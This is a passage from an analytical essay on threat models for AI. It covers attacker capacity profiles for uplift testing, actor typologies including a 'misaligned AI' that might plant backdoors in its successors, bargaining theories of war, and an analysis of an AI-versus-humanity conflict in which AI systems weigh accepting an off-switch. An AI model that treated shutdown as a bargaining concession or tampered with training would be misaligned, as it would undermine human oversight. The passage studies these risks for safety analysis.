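A test that asks a model factual questions about microbes would reveal little about how much it helps an attacker who already knows the answers. Zhang suggests testing the model as a collaborator, by giving it multi-step planning tasks and seeing whether it can help someone overcome practical and logistical obstacles. The human participants should be doctoral or postdoctoral researchers. If the evaluator recruits second-year undergraduates because they are cheaper, the trial will measure the model's value to a less trained attacker.

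The other example is a criminal group of five, coded S3, P2, C2, I3, F3, T2. Its members want money soon. They are fairly good with AI systems and can spend between $50,000 and $1 million, but they know little about any particular target and will spend at most a week on the job.

This group needs the facts that the researcher already has, so an evaluator should test whether the model speeds up research on a target and lets people carry out attacks that would normally take more expertise. Because members can share the work, several linked sessions would represent the group better than one person working alone. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute showing that models succeed at more cyber tasks when testers pay for more computation, so a test that costs a few dollars may badly underestimate what this group could do.

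If someone in a hurry called both the researcher and the group "moderately capable" and gave them the same test, that test would probably be wrong for at least one of them. This is the best argument for filling in all six rows.

The examples also show that the codes are harder to apply than they look. Zhang describes the researcher as having minimal experience with AI beyond basic consumer products, which sounds like S1, yet codes them S2, the tier for people who run their own copy of a model. The difference affects the test because an S1 attacker has to get past the developer's filters and monitoring, while an S2 attacker can download a published model and use it where no developer can watch. Similarly, the criminals are coded I3, the tier for actors who own and control their infrastructure, although they rent theirs. If the person who wrote the definitions applies them loosely, two companies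 working separately are likely to do so more often. Before anyone uses the codes to compare companies, somebody should check how often independent analysts give the same actor the same code.

Zhang wants developers to publish such profiles in their safety policies before testing begins, then report with each new model how the tests matched the profiles. An outside body would audit the profiles and reports and keep a public register. Medical researchers register trials in advance for a similar reason. People who choose a measure after seeing the results tend to choose one that makes the results look good.

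### What a capacity profile assumes

All six attributes measure what an actor can do. Zhang chose them as capacities that would help an adversary cause harm with AI, and so assumes hostile intent rather than rating it. The descriptions of the two examples include the labels "radicalised" and "financially motivated", but the codes do not. The researcher's code therefore also fits many doctoral students who are short of money and spending a few months on an experiment in a shared laboratory.

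This is a sensible assumption for testing a model. Trials that measure uplift ask how much the model would help if somebody tried to do harm, and the answer doesn't depend on how many people would try. A decision about release does depend on it:

Expected successful attacks = people who fit the profile × share who would try × chance of success

Suppose that 100,000 people fit the researcher's profile and that a new model would raise an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 5%. If one in a million of them would try, the model adds 0.004 expected successful attacks. If one in ten thousand would try, it adds 0.4, a hundred times as many. These numbers are invented, but even an evaluator who measured the 1% and the 5% perfectly would not know how many people would try.

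The share of people who would attempt an attack is hard to estimate, even when developers can observe real users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases of scientists whose work could have supported biological weapons. A Hungarian news article, 444.hu's *Maga az Anthropic adott ki közleményt arról, hogy próbálták „rosszindulatú szereplők” biológiai* (2026), reports that these scientists had bypassed regional access controls and tried to hide the real purpose of their work. Anthropic banned the accounts but withheld the institutes' names because it wasn't sure what the scientists intended.

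In one case, a scientist wanted help with a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The project would have altered the virus to spread more easily and evade immunity, which might serve either a vaccine or a weapons programme. Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026) quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying that nobody announces a plan to build a biological weapon "in a comic book kind of way". Anthropic acted on the capability and the part of the behaviour it could see in these cases, and blocked the request without establishing the scientist's motive.

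### Typologies built on motive

Other writers start from what people want. The philosopher Émile Torres has classified agents who might cause mass death by whether they would do so deliberately, like a cult that hopes to end the world, or by error, like a well-meaning laboratory that let a dangerous virus escape. This classification includes the careless actor, whom an Army-style definition of "threat" excludes. In a 2020 essay, David Althaus and Tobias Baumann were more concerned with malevolent leaders, people with traits such as psychopathy and sadism who gain control of a state. Such a leader needs no technical skill because the state supplies it.

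Motive has at least two parts that it helps to rate separately: how bad the world would be if the actor got what it wanted, and how far the actor would go to get it. Many people hold frightening views about the human population and never act on them. The actor's resources are a third thing to rate, and they can change fastest, since a small group may find a rich backer or steal a model overnight.

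Preferences can be rated on a scale. A wish for human extinction is at one end, followed by aims that would make a catastrophe more likely without being one, such as starting a large war. Ordinary aims such as winning elections, cutting crime or raising profits are much further along, and become dangerous only if somebody pursues them at the expense of nearly everything else. The AI firm that wishes nobody harm therefore gets a low score, rather than the zero it got from the formula that multiplies intent by capability. But every business and political party gets a low score too, so the rating can't identify the firms worth worrying about without evidence of what they are willing to do.

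*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) profiles four kinds of actor that might secretly tamper with AI models, for instance by planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until the model meets a particular trigger. It describes each actor's motives, capabilities and possible routes of access, and what would happen if the actor were caught.

| Actor | Motivation | Capability | If caught |
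|---|---|---|---|
| Nation-state | Geopolitical competition, spying, sabotage | Very high | Diplomatic costs, possible sanctions |
| Insider | Ideology, foreign recruitment, personal grievance | High, because of access and knowledge | Criminal prosecution |
| Misaligned AI | Goals that emerged in training | Depends on the model | Retraining or shutdown |
| Terrorist organisation | Political agenda, military advantage | Moderate | Military retaliation, prosecution |

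The authors consider nation-states the most likely to attempt such tampering. They exclude criminal gangs, which have the skills for some of these attacks, because ransomware and theft pay better. A profile based only on capability would give no reason to exclude them. The last column also depends on motive, because the threat of prison is more likely to deter an employee who hopes to enjoy the proceeds than one who expects to become a martyr.

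Personal grievance appears only in the table's row for insiders. That makes sense, because an aggrieved engineer with access to the training data can do far more damage than an aggrieved stranger. But sabotage is rare even though grievances are common, and the table doesn't show how many unhappy employees ever act on theirs. Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely attackers, partly because severe legal penalties deter some of them. A company that treated every complaint about pay as a warning of sabotage would watch many harmless people, and might well create new grievances by doing so. Limiting what any single employee can change without a colleague's approval protects the training data without anyone having to guess who is angry.

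Whether a threat model counts insiders as potential attackers directly affects security. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders from the attackers that one of its security standards had to stop. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. By July 2026 Anthropic's recommendations for developers of the most capable models covered malicious employees with the highest levels of access, including the chief executive.

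The AI in the third row fits awkwardly in a column headed "motivation" because its goals would be a by-product of training. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models probably can't tamper with the training of their successors, but expect that later ones may be able to. Listing the AI as an actor is useful even to someone who doubts that it has goals, because it reminds the defender to check what the system could access, much as listing suppliers does in the NIST scheme.

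### Terrorists, states and the wrong policy

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on his research at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) argued that the choice of actor can reverse a policy recommendation. He said that militaries have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, although people usually discuss such weapons as a threat from terrorists who get hold of an openly released model. Releasing fewer models is the obvious remedy for that threat, but states will have advanced AI whether or not anyone publishes it. If states are the main danger, he suggested, open release might be the better policy because it would give everyone else the means to defend themselves.

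To succeed, the argument would have to show that open models help defenders more than they help the additional attackers who gain access, which Ngo didn't try to do. Zhang reports early polling in which experts leaned towards thinking that attackers would benefit more in cybersecurity, at least in the short term. The argument must also account for who would use a weapon, not just who can build one. Others can retaliate against a state's cities and government, but a small cell with nothing to lose has no such targets.

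Still, Ngo is right that we can't use a threat model that includes only terrorists to compare these policies, because it omits the actor that might change the answer. The criticism applied quite well to the safeguards of the time. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Says It Blocked AI Misuse After Its Whistleblower's Safety Warning* (2026), Anthropic has said that the protections on its 2025 models were mostly meant to stop novices from recreating known biological weapons. The company thought those models were too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research. It no longer makes that claim about its current models, which have stricter limits on biological questions.

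Anthropic has since begun to prepare for stronger opponents. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a February 2026 goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its filters. The method had to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in the company's bug bounty, which pays people for finding weaknesses. Anthropic hoped this would help it stay ahead of even large, state-sponsored teams, and it reported meeting the goal in October. The comparison was demanding, but it didn't include a team with a state's money and years to spend.

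Ngo also proposed analysing threats in terms of "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that try to grab power by illegitimate means, instead of dividing them into misuse by people and misbehaviour by AI. Terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations would both qualify. Defenders wouldn't need to know whether the people or the AIs were in charge, since much of the work is the same either way. For example, monitoring users for misuse requires much the same equipment as monitoring an AI agent, and a hidden trigger planted by a spy is technically similar to a change of behaviour that the AI developed on its own.

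This avoids having to decide what an AI agent intends, but it still requires intent from the coalition as a whole. A company that cuts its safety testing short to beat a competitor isn't trying to grab power, at least not in the ordinary sense, so the definition would exclude it unless it also broke the law in pursuit of power. Ngo noted that people who fear small coalitions worry about AI spreading too widely, while people who fear large ones worry about a few organisations controlling it. Preparing for only one size may make the other more dangerous.

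### Accountability in place of motive

Anthropic's policy suggests that actors can also be sorted by whether they are bound by a credible governance regime. At the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers protect their weights roughly to RAND's fourth security level. The exact requirement depends on the strongest and most plausible threat actors "not bound by a credible governance regime" that enforces the company's safety recommendations. In discussing AI that can automate research, Anthropic explains that actors under such a regime need not treat each other as threats to their weights.

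This is presumably because a regime of this kind would hold all its members to the same safeguards. If one member stole another's model, the victim would lose business, but the thief would still have to filter dangerous requests and guard the weights, whereas a thief outside the regime could run the model without restrictions. On this view, the threat an actor poses depends on whether anyone can make it follow the safeguards, which an analyst can investigate without knowing what the actor wants.

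Accountability has a considerable practical advantage over intent as a way to classify actors, because inspectors can read a firm's test records and visit its data centres but can't inspect its motives. Accountability also remains more reliable when an actor changes its mind, since a firm under new owners would still face the same inspectors. And a firm or government that objects to being listed as a threat can respond by accepting the rules, but it can hardly prove that it has no bad intentions.

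The weak point is the word "credible", because somebody has to decide which regimes are credible, and a group of leading companies or countries could be tempted to recognise only its own. Some actors also break the rules that apply to them. Volkswagen was subject to emissions law when it cheated on its diesel tests. Banerjee and Aarne use this case to illustrate what concentrated power can do without accountability. A regime that relied on companies' own reports would have missed the cheating.

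The phrase also does not remove motive altogether. Anthropic refers to the most "plausible" threat actors, and judging who might plausibly steal a model involves some view of who would want to. A university with excellent hackers and no interest in theft would presumably not set the standard, even though no AI safety regime binds it.

If the careless AI firm operates outside any credible regime, its competitors may have to protect their model weights from it, even if its managers are friendly. But Anthropic wrote the phrase to decide how well developers should protect their models from other people, so this test of accountability would not apply if the firm released a dangerous model of its own.

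## Theories of conflict that neither side set out to start

Governments have long armed against neighbours that have never threatened them, just as a company might guard its model weights against a competitor with friendly managers. Sometimes two governments that would both prefer peace end up at war. Political scientists have several theories of how this happens. These theories matter for threat models because an analyst who looks only for hostile intent could examine both governments, find none and miss the risk of war.

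### Why fighting wastes value

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so in principle they should be able to agree beforehand on something close to the likely outcome and skip the fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops them. He imagined two people who have to divide $100. If they agree on a split, they keep their shares. Otherwise they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole $100. To each person, a fight is worth:

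0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30

Each side can expect $30 from a fight over $100, and the fight wastes the other $40. Any split that gives each side more than $30, such as $45 and $55, leaves both better off than fighting.

The same holds for two states, A and B. Let the whole prize be worth 1 and let p be A's chance of winning a war. If neither state minds risk, both prefer a peaceful division to war whenever:

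p − A's cost of war < A's share < p + B's cost of war

Fearon calls this the bargaining range. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so in this model it exists whenever war costs anything. Conflicting interests therefore can't explain a war by themselves, because both people have good reason to settle even though every dollar one gets is a dollar less for the other.

The result depends on the assumption that leaders don't prefer a 50% chance of everything to a certain half, though Fearon suggests Hitler may have been an exception. It also assumes that leaders weigh the costs of war sensibly and bear them personally, whereas real leaders may be irrational or leave the costs to soldiers and citizens. Fearon thought both problems were important causes of war in practice, but wanted to know whether war could happen without them. He concluded that it could if the two sides hide information, can't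 trust each other to keep a deal, or want something that they can't divide.

### What each side hides

If both people in the example are certain they would win, each values a fight at $80, and no split of $100 gives $80 to both. Rational people with the same evidence should arrive at the same odds, so these two must know different things. They could resolve the difference by talking, but both have a reason to exaggerate.

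An invented case shows how this can lead to war. State A has a 50% chance of winning a prize worth 100, and war would cost it 20. War would cost state B either 10 or 40, and only B knows which. B therefore expects either 40 or 10 from fighting. A can demand 60, which B would accept in either case, or 90, which B would accept only if its cost is high. If A puts a 70% chance on the high cost, the larger demand is worth:

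0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 30 = 72

That is more than the 60 A could get without risking war, so A makes the larger demand and accepts a 30% risk of war. B can say that its cost is low, but it would say so even if its cost were high, so A has no reason to believe it. Fearon proved for a more general version of this game that such announcements do not change the risk of war, at least when A responds to each one with a definite demand.

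Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, the Russians underrated the Japanese army, and the Japanese were willing to compromise if the Russians would too. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts about the army's quality, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. Governments in this position may have to do something expensive or dangerous to be believed, which can start the war they hoped to avoid.

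Private information explains how a war starts better than why it lasts. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that such explanations often fit prolonged conflicts poorly, because after several years of battles each side should have a fair idea of the other's strength. Fearon himself knew of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of their military chances because an opponent refused to back down, although leaders often revise their estimate of the opponent's willingness to fight.

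Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) adds that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Two crises may involve the same uncertainty and only one end in war, and which one does is as much a matter of chance as a coin toss. If Gartzke is right, analysts can use a threat model to identify dangerous situations but not to predict which will end in fighting.

### A deal that nobody can promise to keep

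A commitment problem can cause war even when neither side hides anything. Imagine a prize worth 100 in each of two periods. War costs each side 10, and the winner keeps the prize for both periods. One side is rising, with a 0.3 chance of winning a war now and 0.9 later. Its rival has a 0.7 chance now, so from fighting immediately it expects:

0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130

If the rival waits, the most it can get in the first period is the whole prize, 100. In the second period, the rising side could expect 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 from a war and won't accept less in a settlement. That leaves the rival at most 20, or 120 in total. Attacking is worth 130, so the rival attacks.

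| Outcome | Rival | Rising side | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War now | 130 | 50 | 180 |
| Peace, on the best terms the rival can rely on | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| A deal that both prefer to war | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The last row would give the rival the whole prize now and 40 later. The rising side would agree to this today, since 60 is better than the 50 it expects from war. But once it is strong, it can get 80 by fighting, so it would have reason to break its promise, and the rival knows this. The deal would need a third party to enforce it, and sovereign states usually don't have one.

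Neither side in this example values conflict, and the war leaves them 20 worse off in total. The rival fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an attack. Fearon reads the 1991 war over Kuwait partly this way, since Iraq was never going to invade the United States but might have gained great bargaining power over oil.

When the rival orders its attack, it has hostile intent by any definition. But the expected change in power created that intent, so an analyst who multiplied intent by capability beforehand might have scored both sides at zero when she most needed a warning.

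Either of two changes to this example would make peace possible. If war cost each side 20, fighting now would be worth 120 to the rival and waiting up to 130. If the rising side's later chance of winning were 0.75 instead of 0.9, waiting could bring the rival as much as 135. Fearon notes that a rising state may therefore gain by giving up some of its new strength. European powers sometimes did this when they let rivals take territory to balance their own gains.

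In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Even without attacking anyone, a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans and threatened the stability of Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Germany could not have relied on a Russian promise to hold back once Russia was strong enough to ignore it. Fearon doubts that this fear alone produced the war, since Berlin seems to have hoped at first that Russia would give way. But the fear made German leaders more willing to risk war.

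A large advantage in striking first can also rule out a peaceful split. If whoever attacks first in the $100 example has an 80% chance of winning, a surprise attack is worth $60 to each person, and no split can satisfy both. At 65%, it is worth $45, which narrows the range of peaceful splits to those that give neither person more than $55. Fearon finds this weaker effect more plausible, since the European powers had lived at peace with the same weapons before July 1914.

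Sometimes two sides dispute something that would strengthen whichever side held it. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both governments would have preferred to avoid. Powell attributes such disputes to a large and rapid shift in power, the same mechanism he uses to explain preventive war and the rush to strike first.

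Fearon's third explanation, a prize that the sides can't divide, is the least convincing. Two princes can't both be king of Spain, but in principle they could take turns or draw lots. Fearon notes that Mafia bosses have avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. Powell argues that indivisible stakes are commitment problems too. If two states drew lots for a throne, both would avoid the damage of a war, but the loser could still send in its army.

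AI could shift power without anyone announcing a new weapon. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. A decade later, the field would have made progress that would otherwise have taken a century, and submarines might no longer be able to hide. A state that relies on submarines for its nuclear deterrent would have reason to worry long before then, even if the research had a civilian purpose, such as studying whales.

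### The security dilemma

When no higher authority protects states from each other, a state can also frighten its neighbours by trying to protect itself, because the steps that make it safer can make them less safe. The neighbours arm in response, which seems to confirm the first state's fears. John Herz called this the security dilemma in 1950, and Robert Jervis developed the idea in 1978.

Jervis thought the severity of the security dilemma depended on whether attack is easier than defence and whether outsiders can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Fortifications are reassuring on both counts because they help the defender and can't be moved across a border. The dilemma is worst when attack is easier and the weapons look alike. A dual-use model that finds software flaws comes close to this case.

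Whether AI favours the attacker is less clear. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for managing competition over advanced AI, argues that it often does. Operators of power and water systems may leave known flaws open for years because they can't interrupt the service or because the software's maker has gone out of business, and an attacker needs only one flaw. But the paper accepts that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can be more resilient. AI may therefore help attackers more against a waterworks than against a browser, even when they use the same model on both.

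Fearon objects that the security dilemma doesn't explain war by itself. A state that expects its arms programme to provoke an attack has a reason to negotiate before it builds. If it doesn't expect this, its lack of information explains the war, and we need to know why diplomacy didn't provide that information. So the dilemma accounts well for arms races and suspicion, but they lead to war only if bargaining also fails.

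Randall Schweller raised a more basic objection in the 1990s. If every state wanted only security and all of them knew it, none would have anything to fear. He argued that theories based on fear had overlooked states that want more than they have, as Nazi Germany did. Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd likewise distinguish security-seeking states, which expand only if they think their safety requires it, from greedy states, which would accept losses or risks to expand even if they were already safe. A state can have both motives, since a greedy state can also be afraid.

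Greedy states and security-seeking states call for opposite policies. Firmness may deter a greedy state, but it frightens a security-seeking one into arming. Concessions may calm a security-seeking state but encourage a greedy one to ask for more. A government that mistakes one kind for the other can therefore make matters worse.

Analysts can also label a state "revisionist", meaning that it wants to overturn the existing order, before they have enough evidence that it does. In *Assumption #1*, Ashford (2021) argues that much American strategy is based on the assumption that revisionist states cause great-power competition, which she disputes. She points out that not all rising states are revisionist and that China's intentions remain an open question.

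### Whether a rival's intentions can be known

In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Stephen Walt argued that states form alliances against threats, which don't always come from the most powerful state. He listed four sources of threat: a state's overall power, its nearness, its ability to attack and its perceived aggressive intentions. This helps explain why so many countries sided with the United States during the Cold War, although the American alliance was richer and stronger than the Soviet one. Because intent is only one of the four sources, a strong and well-armed neighbour can be threatening even when nobody is sure what it wants.

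Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argues that a great power can't learn enough about another's intentions to rely on them. In his view, neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide. A democracy can plan a war, and a state that behaves peacefully may be waiting until it is stronger. Leaders can also change their minds, so knowing their present plans would not be enough. In *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, a policy brief based on the article and published by International Security, Rosato warns that great powers respond to this uncertainty by strengthening their forces and alliances, which sets off spirals that may end in arms races, crises or even wars.

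Glaser, Kydd and colleagues replied to Rosato in *Correspondence* (2015). In earlier books, Glaser and Kydd had each argued that some actions give evidence of a state's motives because a greedy state would lose more by taking them than a security-seeking one would. For example, a state that gives up the tanks it would need for an invasion loses little if it never meant to invade.

Suppose an observer thinks a rival state is equally likely to be greedy or security-seeking. If 80% of security-seeking states and only 20% of greedy ones would make a given arms cut, seeing the rival make it should raise the observer's confidence that the rival is security-seeking from 50% to 80%. A speech about peace would leave that confidence at 50%, because both kinds of state would give the speech.

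Kydd's main historical case is the end of the Cold War, when the Soviet Union signed a treaty to destroy missiles and withdrew troops from eastern Europe. Rosato argues in a later book that the superpowers still mistrusted each other and competed for advantage even then, as Britain and the United States had during their supposed reconciliation around 1900.

Part of this disagreement is about how much confidence a government needs. Signals can carry information, and an 80% chance that a rival is peaceful might justify a smaller defence budget. But a one-in-five chance of being wrong is a lot for a government that would be staking its survival on the answer. Rosato seems right that governments can't be certain, but that doesn't mean they should ignore evidence that changes the odds.

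Signals of this kind may be harder to send with AI. Inspectors can watch a crew cut up a tank, but if a government deletes a dangerous model in front of them, they can't be sure it hasn't kept a copy.

But a commitment problem remains even if Rosato's critics are entirely right. In the example with the rising side, the war happens even though each government knows exactly what the other wants, so better intelligence about motives wouldn't have prevented it. A credible limit on the rising side's later strength might have prevented the war.

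### Bostrom's vulnerable worlds

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used similar ideas to classify dangers from technology. He asked what would happen if some future invention made it much easier to devastate civilisation while policing and global government stayed as limited as they are now and people still wanted many different things. He sorted these dangers into four types by who could do the damage and why they would.

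| Type | Who does the damage | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any small group or individual who wants mass destruction | Destruction has become cheap and easy |
| 2a | A few powerful actors, such as states | They face strong incentives to attack, for instance because a first strike looks safe |
| 2b | Very many actors | Each gains from a slightly harmful act, and the harms add up |
| 0 | Whoever tries the technology | It has a hidden danger that nobody understood |

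Bostrom's Type 1 is the familiar terrorist threat. He imagined a world in which anybody could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of metal, some glass and an electric current. Nearly everyone would refrain, but a few people who wanted to do it would be enough to cause disaster. In a Type-2a world, leaders may attack deliberately without having wanted a war beforehand, as in Fearon's model.

The other two types don't require anyone to be hostile. Climate change is the model for Type-2b, since drivers contribute to it without aiming to warm the planet. Before the first nuclear test, Manhattan Project scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which would have been a Type-0 disaster. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and that calculations put the risk below that.

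The scheme covers AI firms that wish nobody harm. A firm that releases a model with a danger its tests couldn't have revealed resembles the scientist in Type 0. A firm that cuts its safety testing because all its competitors do, with each release adding a little to the danger, resembles the driver in Type 2b. These cases need different remedies, since more careful research would help with a hidden danger but wouldn't remove the competitive pressure to test less.

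Bostrom's categories describe situations, so one state or firm can belong to several of them. This overlap helps anyone trying to anticipate harm, but it makes the categories less useful to an official who has to decide which companies to inspect.

### AI systems as parties to a conflict

Several writers apply the theory to AI systems themselves. In 2022 Jesse Clifton and co-authors at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies the worst outcomes of advanced AI, asked when AI systems might fight each other. They distinguished systems that prefer conflict, for instance out of spite or a desire to punish, from systems that would fight only because bargaining had failed.

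In the $100 example, suppose that each side values a dollar lost by the other as much as a dollar gained for itself. The $20 each side spends on fighting no longer deters it, because the other side loses $20 too. An equal split is no better than a fight, and any other split is worse than a fight for one of them. The bargaining range has disappeared, even though both sides have accurate information and could keep a promise.

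Advanced AI systems without spiteful preferences might be better than governments at avoiding war. If two systems could inspect each other's code, they might be able to prove what they know and bind themselves to a deal. They could still clash if each committed to a tough demand before learning about the other's. Developers would therefore need to give systems safe ways to share information and make commitments, and avoid training them in ways that reward spite.

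Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, uses Fearon's model to examine a war between AI systems and humans. He assumes the AI systems have goals that conflict with human goals, can reason about strategy, and are about as powerful as humanity. Much weaker systems would pose little danger, and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain with people.

Goldstein expects the two sides to disagree about who would win. A score on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of military strength, and there would be no earlier war to learn from. Many people might also refuse to believe that software could beat them. In the $100 example, if humans put their chance of winning at 100% and the AI systems put theirs at 50%, humans will demand at least $80 and the systems at least $30, for a total of $110, which is more than there is to share.

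He also expects a commitment problem, because AI systems tend to improve, sometimes suddenly, as developers use more data and computing power. Humans would be in the position of the declining rival. Some compromises would also shift power. The systems would become weaker if they agreed to an off-switch, and stronger if humans agreed to let them improve themselves. It would be hard to find terms that neither side could later exploit, as it was with the Finnish islands.

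If war did start, the two sides might struggle to limit it. Goldstein describes a game in which each side chooses limited or total war:

- If both choose limited war, each gets 0.4.
- If both choose total war, each gets 0.1.
- If they choose differently, the side that chose total war gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing.

With these payoffs, a side does better by choosing limited war only if it thinks the other side is more than 50% likely to choose it too. Human enemies can gain that confidence from boundaries that both recognise, such as coastlines, the distinction between soldiers and civilians or the taboo on nuclear weapons. AI systems may have no territory or civilians, so it is unclear what humans could spare in return for AI systems sparing theirs.

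Fearon doubts that a few states would have much trouble with a game like this, since they could talk to each other. Goldstein argues that talking may not help if the two sides have nothing comparable to exchange. That is plausible for cities and civilians, but less so for power stations and data centres, which both sides might need.

His remedies include better measurement of what AI systems can do, limits on how fast they improve, property rights that would let them trade, and even territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica. Some of these remedies conflict. For example, he suggests building systems that think in very different ways so that they can't easily unite against people. But if the systems can't act together, they can't keep a bargain as a group, because any of them could break it.

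The largest assumption is that AI systems would form a side. Goldstein describes how they might do so, through strikes, pooled money and mutual protection, but capable systems would not necessarily do any of these things. If systems mostly work for rival companies and governments, the bargain may need to be between humans with conflicting interests.

### Deterring states and disarming terrorists

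Hendrycks and colleagues want states to deter each other and to deny AI to "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. They think states can influence each other's choices through threats, but that rogue actors are too unpredictable for that. In the formula that multiplies intent by capability, deterrence is meant to reduce the intent of powerful states, and denial is meant to reduce the capability of rogue actors.

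*Superintelligence Strategy* calls the deterrence between states Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state tries to build an AI system that would let it dominate the others, its rivals will sabotage the project, so a state that expects this should not try. The paper describes a ladder of responses that rises from spying to covert interference with training, open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities.

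They argue that defence would be very difficult. Burying a large data centre could make it take three to five times as long to build and push total spending into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and it would not protect against a disloyal employee. They recommend that states keep the peace by making the escalation ladder clear, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

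To counter rogue actors, the paper recommends that governments track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium, that AI companies protect their model weights, and that safeguards block dangerous requests. None of these measures requires knowing what a particular terrorist is planning.

Deterrence under MAIM doesn't depend on hostile intent either, although "Superintelligence Strategy" speaks of constraining intent. The paper says that states compete to be safe and need not want to dominate. A state's project threatens its rivals whether the state controls a very powerful system or loses control of one. The "intent" that MAIM acts on is therefore the decision to go ahead with the project, which a frightened state could make as easily as an ambitious one.

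One objection to MAIM is that its trigger is much less obvious than that of nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is hard to miss, whereas a state that wants to stop a dangerous AI project has to judge how close it is to success. This is difficult because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Inspections would help, but a government might reasonably fear that inspectors would steal its research or find targets for sabotage. The authors hope that AI systems could one day carry out inspections without revealing secrets, though they call the idea speculative.

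Nuclear deterrence works partly because submarines and hidden missiles let a state absorb an attack and still retaliate, so it can wait. Under MAIM, a state has to sabotage its rival's project before the project succeeds. A worried state therefore does better by attacking early, like the declining rival in the commitment problem. A state that expects sabotage also has reason to hide its project or hurry it. Threats meant to prevent a race could thus make the race faster and harder to observe.

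The threat also has to be believable. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A state planning to attack a nuclear power's data centres would have to consider how its target might respond, and the target might guess that the attacker would back down. Covert sabotage is less dangerous, but the project may recover and its owners may hold a grievance.

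*Superintelligence Strategy* says that MAIM requires destabilising AI to stay in the hands of rational actors. Fearon's model suggests that this wouldn't be enough to prevent war, since rational leaders who don't want to fight can still end up doing so. Distinguishing rational states from rogue ones also requires judgements about character and intentions that Rosato would say nobody can make reliably.

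Tracking chips is meant to deny capability by making a powerful model harder to train, but someone who downloads published weights avoids that step and needs far fewer chips. The proposal would therefore also restrict dangerous weights, which works only if every developer able to produce them cooperates.

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as a description of a situation that already exists. If governments would sabotage a threatening project anyway, they are probably safer with agreed warnings and inspections than without them. This is a good argument for such measures, but it doesn't show that the arrangement would be stable. Pruet and colleagues, who interviewed senior national security figures, list the proposal among several competing views and report that the field has no consensus on how to preserve international security once AI is powerful. None of their interviewees was confident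 that they could predict the future or that they knew the best course of action.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would be especially hard on private firms. The "AI Manhattan Projects" that Hendrycks and colleagues see under way have corporate backers, so the data centre that alarms a foreign government may belong to a company whose managers have no quarrel with anyone. A rival state might sabotage the company because its research was going well. Proving its good intentions wouldn't protect it, because the rival would also have to consider who might later take control of the system, including the company's own government.

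## What past wars, rebellions and attacks show about interests, grievances and capability

Records of past conflicts can help show whether people fight mainly because their interests conflict, because they feel wronged or because they have the means. Most of the evidence concerns civil wars, which are far more common than wars between states. *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (Fearon and Laitin, 2003) counts about 127 civil wars and 25 wars between states from 1945 to 1999. The civil wars killed at least 16.2 million people, about five times as many as the wars between states. The median civil war lasted roughly six years, compared with under three months for wars between states.

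### Why some countries have civil wars

Studies of civil war often compare grievance and opportunity as explanations for rebellion. If grievance is the better explanation, rebellions should break out where people have unusually good reasons to be angry, such as repression or inequality. The argument for opportunity is that people are angry almost everywhere, so rebellions should break out where somebody can pay for one and survive it.

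In *Greed and grievance in civil war*, Collier and Hoeffler (2004) compared greed and grievance as explanations for civil war, using 79 wars in 161 countries between 1960 and 1999. They counted a conflict as a civil war if it killed at least 1,000 people a year in combat and each side suffered at least 5% of the deaths. They divided the period into five-year episodes and looked for what distinguished the episodes in which a war began.

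Their measures of grievance included inequality, lack of political rights, and ethnic and religious divisions. For opportunity, they used exports of raw materials, which rebels can loot or tax, and the number of emigrants who might send rebels money. They also used economic growth and boys' enrolment in secondary school, on the theory that young men with good prospects are harder to recruit. As an example, they pointed to the Russian civil war, when soldiers deserted ten times as often in summer as in winter because most were peasants who had a harvest to bring in.

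The statistical model adds up a country's characteristics, each with its own weight, to get a score W. It then converts the score into a probability:

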